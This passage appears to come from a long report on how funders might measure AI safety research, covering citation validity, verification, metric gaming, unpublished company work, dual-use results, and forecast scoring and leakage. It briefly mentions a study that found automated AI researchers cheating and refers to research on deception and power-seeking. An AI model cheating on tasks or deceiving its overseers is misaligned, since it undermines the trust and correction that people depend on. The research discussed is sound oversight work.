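One way to test citations is to compare them with the opinions of people who have read the papers. The best opportunity to do this came from Britain's 2014 Research Excellence Framework, in which expert panels graded university research for originality, significance and rigour. *The Metric Tide* (2015), a report from HEFCE, the body that then funded English universities, matched 149,670 submissions to 15 indicators, including citations. The table shows the results for work published in 2008, which had the most time to collect citations.

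| Panel's grade | Submissions | Average citations | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4* (highest) | 5,040 | 74.0 | 40 |
| 3* | 10,885 | 26.8 | 17 |
| 2* | 4,355 | 14.1 | 8 |
| 1* | 525 | 12.9 | 4 |
| Unclassified | 260 | 40.8 | 15 |

Among graded work, better grades went with more citations. The unclassified group is an exception, partly because panels left some work unclassified for reasons unrelated to quality, such as doubts about the submitting author's contribution. HEFCE adds that some citations may be criticisms.

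The rank correlation between citations and grades was 0.38 for work from 2008 but only 0.15 for work from 2013, which was about a year old when the panels met. Citations are therefore a poor way for a funder to judge last year's grants. Normalising for field raised the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.28 across all years and left it at 0.38 for 2008 alone.

The results also varied widely between fields. The next table shows some fields relevant to AI safety, with clinical medicine for comparison. HEFCE predicted that every submission with at least 41 citations would have the top grade.

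| Field (2008 publications) | Correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.68 | 49% | 93% |
| Computer science | 0.48 | 70% | 33% |
| Politics and international studies | 0.15 | 20% | 2% |
| Law | 0.11 | 25% | 2% |

In computer science, a high citation count was fairly good evidence that a panel would rate the work highly, but two thirds of the top-graded work fell below the cut-off for a high count. A lower cut-off would have included more of it, but also more work that the panel graded lower. In politics and law, citations were close to useless, so a funder should be especially wary of using them to judge research on AI regulation. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022), a later study of 87,739 journal articles, used field-normalised counts and found a positive correlation between citations and quality in every academic field,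 though it was very weak in some.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS machine learning conference with the papers' citation counts seven years later. The conference had received 1,678 papers and accepted 414. The comparison used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result.

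| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence in the review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score had no detectable relationship with later citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other authors also find easier to cite. Cortes and Lawrence could trace only some of the 1,264 rejected papers, but one of those has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at identifying the best.

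The result for accepted papers is less damning than it looks, partly because reviewers had already removed most of the low-scoring papers, and a correlation usually shrinks when the range of scores is narrow. The scores were also noisy. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

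Noise in peer review makes any comparison with citations harder to interpret. At NeurIPS 2021, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). The committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted. Each committee chose between 25 and 29 papers for special presentation, but they agreed on only three. About a third of the time, even co-authors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better.

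The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. HEFCE's correlation of 0.48 between citations and grades in computer science is not far below that, though the exercises differ too much for a strict comparison. We shouldn't expect citations to match a panel's grades much better than another panel's grades would. But some of the agreement between citations and grades may arise because panel members know which papers are famous.

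Neither measure was designed to capture usefulness for safety. A panel can rate a paper highly even if no developer ever uses it. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, reviewed decades of research and concluded that citations reflect some aspects of scientific impact and relevance, but found no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society. A safety funder should care most about soundness and value to society, since an unsound result can lead a company to trust a safeguard that doesn't work.

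There is now some evidence that citations do reflect quality. *Citation metrics covary with researchers' assessments of the quality of their works* asked researchers to rate their own publications and found that those rated higher for solidity, originality, scientific importance and societal impact tended to have more citations. The correlation was highest for scientific importance, but even that was not very strong. Researchers may also rate their papers more highly because they know others have cited them.

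Averaging citation counts over many papers cancels random errors, such as those caused by a reviewer's mood or a lucky early mention, so citations can be a better signal for a thousand papers than for one. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all papers in a research area share, such as those caused by rapid growth or a fashionable subject, and these matter most when comparing areas.

A direct test would compare citations with uptake by developers. A funder could take 200 safety papers from 2023, have coders record which ones developers tested or deployed, and check whether those papers had more citations than others from the same subfield and year. If they did, citations would be a cheap, early substitute for tracking uptake. The sample would need to include papers with few citations to show how much useful work citations miss.

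### Citations and verification

A highly cited finding may never have been checked. Later authors can repeat a claim from a paper's abstract, and after enough repetitions it may look well established. This is especially dangerous in safety research, where researchers often claim that a system will not do something, and a single overlooked failure can refute such a claim.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs that the claims in ten alignment papers had been checked. Four were about training models with human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim.

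Zero out of ten doesn't mean that the rate in the whole field is zero. Navaie uses the Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. When none of n papers has a feature, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

upper bound = 1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²)

For ten papers, this is 3.84 ÷ 13.84, or 27.8%, so the sample is compatible with any verification rate from zero to just over a quarter. If the true rate were 20%, a random sample of ten would contain no verified papers about 11% of the time.

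The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in reading the papers. Navaie coded every paper alone, so we don't yet know how often a second reader would have disagreed. If Navaie noticed only half of the checks that existed, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 56%. Navaie's argument that the upper bound shows verification can't be common, even if the coding missed some cases, is therefore too strong.

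Other teams usually try to replicate a result after it is published, so the original paper can't cite their work. The pilot is therefore mainly evidence about checks made before publication. To find later checks, an analyst would have to read the papers that cite the original and see whether any of them report a replication.

This evidence supports only the weak claim that independent checks before publication are probably not routine in alignment research. Navaie calls the results indicative and is carrying out a larger study of at least 30 papers with two coders. If none of 30 papers had independent verification, the upper bound on the share of papers that have it would fall to about 11%.

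A funder could learn more from citations by sorting them by how the citing papers use the work. Of 100 papers that cite a paper on detecting deception, perhaps 90 mention it in passing, eight use its method, and two repeat its experiment on other models. The funder would learn far more about whether the method works from those two than from the other 98, especially if one of the repeat experiments failed. A language model could do the first sort cheaply, leaving people to read the few papers that tested the claim.

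### When funders reward citations

Once money depends on citations, researchers have a reason to change their work to attract more of them. *How metrics affect peer review for academic jobs and grants* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and Reymert, 2021) reports that reviewers use publication and citation numbers extensively when judging grant proposals and job candidates, though very few treat them as the only sign of the best research. The paper warns that this may affect which subjects researchers choose, especially early in their careers.

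In AI safety, pressure to earn citations would favour surveys, benchmarks and crowded subjects. A young researcher choosing between interpretability and a small subfield such as control can expect a much larger audience for interpretability. If funders then treat the resulting citations as evidence that interpretability is more useful, they will give it even more money, even if everyone involved acts honestly.

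Some researchers may cite strategically when citations affect their careers. In 2011 Italy introduced rules that tied important career steps to bibliometric indicators. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) measured the share of citations to Italian research that came from Italy itself, and compared it with the equivalent share for other leading economies from 2000 to 2016. Italy's share rose after the new rules and became the highest in the group. Baccini and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that authors cited themselves more and formed "citation clubs" to cite one another. A comparison between countries can't prove motives, but the timing fits, and Italy had the lowest rate of international collaboration in the group, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

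Citation scores are easier to manipulate in small fields than in large ones. Suppose five safety teams each publish six papers a year and each choose one paper to promote. If every paper unnecessarily cites the other four teams' chosen papers, each chosen paper gains 24 citations a year. In a field where the average is 6, the normalised score of a paper with 12 genuine citations would rise from 2 to about 6. In a field where the average is 80, the same scheme would add only 0.3. A funder can exclude self-citations fairly easily, but these citations look much the same as those between colleagues working on a common problem.

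Writing with language models could make paper and citation counts harder to interpret. If a model halves the time needed to write up an experiment, a team can publish more papers without learning anything more, and each paper's references add to citation counts. Normalisation would correct for a rise that affected a whole field equally, but not for differences between teams, so teams that adopted the tools first could appear more productive merely because they wrote faster. Authors who let a model suggest references may also cite papers they haven't read, which would make a citation weaker evidence that the cited work was used. Funders can reduce these distortions by comparing papers only with others from the same year and by counting completed experiments instead of manuscripts.

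Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023) argue in *In defense of quantitative metrics in researcher assessments* that the alternative, expert assessment, is expensive and prone to error, and can't work where institutions don't reward merit. They think metrics could improve research practice if they are rigorous, adjusted for field and centrally produced. Their criticism of expert assessment is a fair one for safety funding, where a small number of grantmakers often know the applicants personally, and a researcher they don't know can use well-cited work as evidence of merit.

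Evaluators usually compromise by combining several indicators with expert reading. The independent review behind *The Metric Tide* advised British funders against replacing their panels with metrics. The British Academy's *Metrics 'cannot replace peer review' in the next REF* (2015) reports its conclusion that no set of numbers was likely to capture the panels' judgements. This combination of indicators and reading is harder to game because a team that trades citations must also impress a reader, who may notice that the references are irrelevant.

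The mixture needs indicators that a team can't raise all at once. Citations, downloads and social media posts all measure attention, so one publicity campaign could increase all three. HEFCE warned that funders using tweets as a measure would struggle to separate genuine interest from an author's own promotion. Records of deployment or independent replication complement citations better, because a developer or another laboratory must spend its own time on the method to produce them.

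Expert readers make mistakes too, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, so a funder could use citations to decide which papers need another reader. Two people might read a random sample of funded papers without seeing the citation counts. A third person would then read the papers whose citation counts differed most from the first two readers' judgments. A paper that both readers admired but nobody cited may deserve a follow-up grant, and a highly cited paper that both thought unsound may need a replication.

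## What the published record leaves out

Publication counts, citation scores and growth forecasts all rely on databases, many of which contain little of what safety researchers post on forums, blogs and company websites. They also exclude anything an organisation keeps private. Some of the results they do contain make systems safer but also help people build more capable systems or misuse existing ones. Publication counts include all of these results as progress.

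The evidence suggests that the share of research a database misses varies a lot between areas, so a funder who uses the database to rank areas may get the order wrong.

### Forums, blogs and web pages

Librarians call reports, blog posts and other material outside journals and conferences "grey literature". *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected alignment research from many kinds of source, including 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment researchers), 1,326 items from blogs and 707 papers from arXiv. A search of arXiv alone would have found about a sixth of these 4,171 items. It would probably have missed less than five sixths of the findings, since many posts are short or only comment on other people's work.

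Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work appeared mostly on the Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so a count of arXiv papers would make theorists look less productive than they were. The apparent drop in the collection's arXiv papers after 2019 was only a result of how the team had gathered them.

*Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Forum their main platform for sharing research. The share may well be lower today, because most of the recent growth in conference papers on safety came from people with no confirmed link to safety organisations, many of whom may never have posted there.

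Collecting papers by following citations still misses some safety research. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 forum post, describes a database that started from about 350 papers. Its creator collected roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of these, and had Anthropic's model Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently judged to be about safety. The creator warns that the method under-represents blog posts and anything without an arXiv version. The database had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability work, and lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes.

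A commenter who used to work with that team noted that the arXiv copies of the missing papers had almost no citations. Other researchers probably cite the web versions instead. A database that tracks only the arXiv copies could therefore make an influential paper look almost unused. The commenter added that the web pages contain many extra results, so a database that includes a paper may still miss some of the team's findings.

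If a database includes forums and websites, it may count the same finding as a forum post, an arXiv paper and a conference paper, which overstates the area's output. Counting findings instead of documents avoids this, but someone has to read the documents to decide which ones report the same finding.

Company reports can also appear late. In April 2025, Google told Fortune that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was forthcoming. A week later, Google had not published a model card, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Earlier that year, OpenAI had released the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late. An analyst who checked between either model's release and the publication of its report would have found no safety results for that model.

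### Research that stays private

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI, decided to keep most of its results internal. Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

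Soares worried that an insight about alignment might also help people build more capable systems. Researchers who shared this worry were avoiding whole lines of thought, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. The policy would also save MIRI the time it spent explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. Soares accepted that it had substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and help others make progress, and donors would find it harder to judge whether its work deserved support.

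Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly. A count of MIRI's publications would have fallen about as much whether or not he was right, so it can't show whether productivity rose. The work MIRI continued to publish isn't a fair sample either, since staff chose what to release. *What I’ll be doing at MIRI*, for example, describes a researcher's agreement with MIRI to exempt one research agenda from the policy. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research, and that it had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding in time. Outsiders can't tell from this what the private research had achieved.

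Commercial laboratories have other reasons for secrecy. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) lists a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals among the changes. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company had held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All three articles summarise the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another.

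Even a short embargo can create a false trend. Suppose a laboratory finishes 40 papers a year at a steady pace and starts holding each one for six months. Outsiders will see 20 new papers in the first year and 40 a year after that. An analyst would wrongly conclude that output had halved and then doubled. The reported DeepMind embargo covers only some papers, so its effect would be smaller.

OpenAI may publish most of its research on existential risk but little of its safety work on practical problems such as hate speech and prompt injection. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in the MATS training programme, quotes Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, as writing that most of its safety work goes unpublished. They could both be right, because French-Owen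 was describing safety work that focused mainly on practical problems.

Published work may also be more encouraging than private work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher there said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Anthropic staff described a freer policy but said teams weigh the value of publishing against the time it takes.

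The post suggests several commercial motives for withholding safety research. A company might want an advantage over its rivals if regulation tightens, or might fear criticism for not using a safeguard it had found but considered too expensive. The author calls parts of this speculative and thinks that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished work. The motive matters for measurement because busy researchers will mostly leave small improvements unpublished, whereas a company guarding a commercial advantage would withhold its most valuable results.

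Government testers have security reasons to keep some of their work secret. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models from leading companies. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same, so an institute may have good reason to report its conclusion without the method. If it does, outside researchers can't judge how thorough the test was.

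There is little sign that companies have become more open overall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found the industry was withholding key information. According to the headline of a 2026 *Science* article quoted by the blog Roughly Daily, AI's top startups are barely publishing their research. But companies still publish some detailed safety work, including Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers, which reported the cheating it found. An analyst therefore can't correct for secrecy by adding the same percentage to every company or topic.

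### What company papers can show

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, then searched arXiv for papers with relevant titles whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers and assigned each to one area. They also considered how research in each area could benefit a company, partly to compensate for work that companies don't publish. The table shows the five areas that matter most here.

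| Area | Papers | How the work could benefit a company |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 | It makes models much more helpful to users |
| Interpretability | 19 | Developers can improve models more easily when they understand them |
| Robustness | 10 | Customers can use models for higher-stakes tasks |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Companies can show regulators and the public that models are safe |
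| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, since limits on power-seeking could make models less useful |

An outsider can infer from this that the companies put substantial effort into human feedback and interpretability. The order of the other areas is less certain. Delaney and colleagues think that robustness research is especially likely to go unpublished, because it could help attackers, and that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish. If the companies published all their interpretability work but held back nine robustness papers, the two areas would have the same number of papers. If they published all their robustness work but held back just two evaluation papers, evaluations would actually be ahead of robustness.

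One company's publishing choices can also determine how large a research area looks. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic (their corrected total for the area is 19). If Anthropic had kept its work private, interpretability might have looked smaller than robustness.

The study found one paper on model organisms and none on multi-agent safety or control. Delaney and colleagues combined these counts with their analysis of incentives and concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without outside funding. They left control off this list even though it had no papers. Considering incentives alongside paper counts is a sensible way to use incomplete data, but an incentive shows only what a company might want to do, and its researchers may already be working privately on an area that looks neglected.

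*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. It found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing before deployment. Companies may be neglecting what happens after deployment, or they may be studying it with user data they don't want to share. A count of papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

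### Results that can increase risk

Citation counts don't show whether a paper was used to advance safety or capabilities. Suppose a paper explains how language models retrieve facts. One team uses it to detect when a model is lying, and another uses it to make models cheaper to train. If both teams cite the paper, each citation adds one to the paper's count. An analyst could sort the citing papers into safety and capabilities, but would still miss any application that a company may never publish, and one application to a major commercial model may matter more than 50 academic papers.

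The overall effect of safety research can be hard to judge, as reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. This technique trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, and it makes a model less likely to insult users and more likely to do what they ask. As *On closed-door AI safety research* points out, it also made chatbots commercially successful, which brought money for more capabilities research. The area with the most papers in Delaney and colleagues' count therefore also has large effects on capabilities.

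A safety technique can make each use of a model safer and still increase the total number of accidents. Suppose a technique cuts the rate of serious accidents per use by 10%, but makes models so useful that people use them 20% more. Serious accidents then rise by 8%, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If use grew by less than about 11%, they would fall. A complete assessment would also account for the benefits of the extra use and whether people had switched from a more dangerous system.

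Researchers disagree about whether this problem justifies withholding work on interpretability. Supporters of publication can point out that better interpretability tools could reveal whether a model has dangerous capabilities or is deceiving its users. Delaney and colleagues note that much of this research doesn't need the largest models, which makes it well suited to universities, where academics can build on and check one another's published findings.

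But researchers who understand a model better may also find ways to make it more capable. Delaney and colleagues accept that interpretability could speed up progress in deep learning generally. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives an example of work that a company might be right to withhold: interpretability findings that point to possible improvements in a model.

Whether to withhold a result depends largely on who would use it first. A tool that finds signs of deception may help safety teams immediately but offer little to anyone building a faster model, while an explanation of why a design wastes computing might do the reverse. Secrecy gives less protection when the developer of a powerful model makes the discovery, because that developer can still use it. The computer scientist Emma Pierson, quoted by Roughly Daily, argues that AI research risks accelerating dangerous models whether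 researchers publish it or keep it secret. Withholding a result makes more sense for a small nonprofit that won't build powerful models.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors propose assessing, before expanding a research area, how far general progress in AI would help solve the area's problems and how far progress in the area would make AI more capable. Ren and colleagues' correlations are relevant to the first question but not the second. Even if a safety score is unrelated to capability across existing models, the research behind it could help someone build a more capable model.

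Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish honesty from truthfulness. A truthful model gives correct answers, so making it more truthful partly means making it more knowledgeable. An honest model only has to say what it believes, so researchers can work on honesty without improving the model's knowledge. They still see some risk, because a method for detecting lies could uncover knowledge that a model had not revealed and so make it more useful. Research on making models averse to gaining power carries less of this risk, since it restricts what a model can do.

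The proposal makes researchers state their assumptions so that others can challenge them. But researchers usually assess their own areas, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did, and may underestimate the harm. The test also favours research that companies have little reason to use. For example, Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that making models averse to power could reduce their economic value. A funder should therefore compare the expected safety benefit with the expected effect on capabilities, rather than require that there be no effect on capabilities.

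Soares gives reasons to doubt that anyone can predict these effects for basic theory. He compares two advances in mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so users know how large an error could be, but it doesn't make ordinary calculations faster. Probability theory doesn't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that do. Soares could not tell which advance MIRI's work would resemble, and thought an idea's consequences might take five or ten years to appear. This uncertainty supports caution with broad new theories, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a narrow test whose uses are easier to foresee.

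### Estimating what is missing

An analyst can estimate how much public work a database misses by sampling reference lists. The analyst chooses recent papers and posts in one research area and draws references from them at random. Coders who don't know what the database contains then decide which references report results in that area. The database's estimated coverage is the share of those references that it includes.

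Reference lists are useful for finding work that the published record leaves out, because authors cite the sources they used regardless of where they appeared. For example, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites Anthropic's and Redwood Research's blogs, a Substack essay, a short forum entry and a 1962 RAND memorandum, alongside many arXiv papers.

If a database includes 45 of 100 results sampled from papers' references, its estimated coverage is 45%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 36% to 55%. The true uncertainty is larger, because references in the same paper tend to come from the same few communities. The estimate will also usually be too high, because authors are more likely to cite work that is easy to find and can't cite private results they have never heard of.

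Estimating private work requires help from people inside the organisation. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies could give outside auditors full access to their safety research under confidentiality agreements. An auditor could count results by the rule analysts use for public work and publish only the total and a broad judgement of quality. Donors to an organisation like MIRI could commission a similar review. The organisation might still show the auditor only its best work, and readers would have to trust a judgement they couldn't check.

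Sharing results among companies is easier to arrange, but outsiders learn less from it. According to the same post, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025, through the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The public description doesn't appear to cover safeguards or how binding the agreement is. Such exchanges could stop companies from duplicating one another's work, but they don't let a funder count that work.

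Under delayed disclosure, a laboratory would log each result with its date and release it after a fixed period, unless an independent reviewer agreed that it was still dangerous. Outsiders could then check how much of the laboratory's work they had missed. If a laboratory logged 50 results in 2026 and published 30 of them by the end of that year, analysts would eventually learn from the full log that their count for 2026 covered 60% of its work, and could use that figure to correct later counts. This takes years, and the correction may be wrong if the laboratory becomes more or less secretive in the meantime.

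Until better data exist, analysts should report a range for each area instead of a single count:

estimated results = visible results ÷ coverage

In this invented example, area A publishes mostly at conferences, while researchers in area B use forums and keep some work private.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible results | 60 | 30 |
| Estimated coverage | 80–100% | 25–60% |
| Estimated results | 60–75 | 50–120 |

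Area A has twice as many visible results as Area B, but the ranges for their estimated totals overlap, so a funder can't tell which area produced more. If B's coverage is above 50%, B has fewer than 60 results and A is ahead whatever its own coverage. If B's coverage is below 40%, B has more than 75 results and is ahead. Between 40% and 50%, the ranking also depends on A's coverage. The funder doesn't need an exact figure for B's coverage, so a modest sample of reference lists and a few confidential interviews might be enough to settle the ranking.

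It can be clear which area was more productive even when it is unclear which produced more results in total. Suppose A used 30 researcher-years and B used 15. Based on the visible counts, both areas produced two results per researcher-year. Correcting for coverage gives 2 to 2.5 for A and 3.3 to 8 for B, so B was more productive throughout the range. This holds as long as B used fewer than 20 researcher-years, but the funder would have to check B's staffing figure carefully, because an organisation that keeps its results private may not reveal how many people worked on them.

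## How forecasts of research can be checked

Even with better records of past research, a funder would still need to forecast what the next grants will produce. Sceptics doubt that anyone can test such forecasts well enough to base funding decisions on them, because research results arrive slowly and depend on who got funded. Supporters think ordinary scoring methods can distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones, provided the funder sets up the test before the results are in.

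### From a question to a score

Testing a forecast starts with a question that will have a clear answer. A funder might ask whether, by 31 December 2028, at least two of five named companies will report using a new method for finding hidden goals on a released model. The resolution criteria should also state which documents count, who decides unclear cases, and what happens if two of the companies merge. Some questions will still be resolved incorrectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that an automated search system resolved.

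Forecasters give their probabilities, and the funder dates them and stores them where nobody can change them. The funder should keep every forecast, since a forecaster who makes 40 forecasts and later shows only the best ten will look skilled.

The funder also chooses a simple baseline forecast in advance. For a yes-or-no question, the baseline might always give the base rate from earlier cases, and for a count of papers it might repeat last year's number. A score is hard to interpret without this comparison. For example, the 10% precision of ETO's old growth model could be well above chance or barely above it, depending on the base rate.

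The Brier score is a common way to score probabilities. If p is the forecast probability of "yes", and y is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. In this example, the rival says one third every time.

| Forecast | Outcome | Forecaster's squared error | Rival's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.444 |
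| 0.3 | No | 0.09 | 0.111 |
| 0.6 | No | 0.36 | 0.111 |
| Average | | 0.163 | 0.222 |

The forecaster's score is about 27% better than the rival's, but three cases are too few to show that the forecaster is more skilled. If the forecaster had assigned the same three numbers to the questions at random, there would have been a one in three chance of putting the 0.8 on the only "yes" and getting the same score. If the first answer had been "no", the forecaster would have done worse than the rival, scoring 0.363 against 0.111. The rival also had an unfair advantage, because its forecast of one third matched the share of "yes" answers in these three cases, which nobody knew beforehand.

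Even 100 questions may be too few to tell which of two forecasters is better. Suppose one forecaster scores better than the other by an average of 0.02 per question, and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.02, as large as the advantage. After 400 questions, it is 0.01, so the advantage is twice the standard error and less likely to be due to luck.

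This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and research questions often aren't. Twenty forecasts about different monitoring methods could all fail together if models stopped writing out their reasoning. A forecaster whose answers all rely on one such assumption has a good chance of coming either first or last. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each one. Rewarding only the top forecaster encourages this, so funders should pay for average accuracy over several years.

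With enough cases, the funder can also check calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen, and so on for other probabilities. This matters to a funder who multiplies a project's chance of success by its value. But good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. Exactly 1% of them do, so the calibration is perfect. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, since one front-runner in five won instead of one in ten, but the forecast is much more informative. It also has a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

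A weakness of Brier scores is that they depend heavily on how common the event is. A forecaster who always predicts the correct base rate b will score b × (1 − b) on average. This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time but only 0.038 for events that happen 4% of the time, which is roughly the rate of extreme growth in large research clusters. A score of 0.05 on such clusters would look excellent but be worse than the score from always predicting the base rate.

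Averaging scores across rare and common events can hide the skill a funder most wants. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no special skill on the common ones scores 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events but moderate skill on the common ones scores about 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. If breakthroughs are rare, the funder should score forecasts of them separately.

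### Why tests on the past mislead

A retrospective test is the quickest way to get hundreds of scored cases. The tester gives a forecasting system only the information available in, say, 2020, and compares its forecasts with what had happened by 2023. The danger is leakage, where information from after 2020 reaches the system.

Citation data can easily leak the outcome that a model is supposed to forecast. A database downloaded today includes all the citations that a 2018 paper has received since, so a model asked to identify the promising papers of 2018 could find the answer in its input. The benchmark in *LLM4Impact* (2026) prevents most of this leakage by cutting off all citation counts at the year the tested paper appeared. A cut-off by year might still include 11 months of later citations for a paper published in January, so a cut-off by month would be safer where the data allow it.

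Leakage can also come from how a tester divides the data. Testers usually fit a model to one set of cases and score it on another. If they divide the cases at random, both sets cover the same years, and a model can learn about a boom from one set and recognise it in the other, as ETO's neural network may have done. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on methods that predict how posts, products and papers spread. On citations to physics papers, a random split inflated one leading method's score by 151.3% compared with a split by date. It also changed which method came first. The team's own method won under the split by date, so the team had an interest in that ranking, but the inflation in the rival method's score doesn't depend on how well the team's method performs.

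A time-based split trains the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones. *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) describes a version in which the test papers appeared and received their citations after the training papers. Because the model can't learn from the newest papers, it is worse at judging recent research. A funder could test a method this way, then retrain it on all the data before making real forecasts.

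The outcomes used for training, as well as the papers, need to predate the test period. If a model forecasts growth over three years and the test begins in 2020, the outcome of a training case from 2019 runs until 2022 and overlaps the test period by two years. The last safe training case is from 2017, because its outcome was complete by 2020.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the question is being scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed before 2026, when she would have turned 100. Similarly, if a test in 2026 contains only resolved questions and asks whether anyone will prove a conjecture by 2035, somebody must already have proved it. Paleka and colleagues found that such questions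 made up at least 3.8% of one dataset and 10% of another. A tester can avoid them by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

Date limits on search engines don't fully keep out later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages from after December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may have been old, but the search engine probably ranked them using newer information.

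### What a language model already knows

A language model tested on past questions may have learned the outcomes in training, and telling it to ignore them doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on questions that resolved before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so a tester reading it would rarely have noticed the problem.

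However, this before-and-after comparison can suggest leakage where there is none. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. The training data could not have contained the answers, yet four of the models did significantly better on the older questions. A model's training data are more informative about events soon after its cutoff than about events a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even when nothing has leaked.

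Zhang and Stadie offer two better tests. The first looks for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, which suggests leakage because accuracy would normally decline gradually. The second compares the model with a similar one that has seen none of the answers. Li and colleagues report figures that allow a rough version of this comparison. Lower Brier scores are better.

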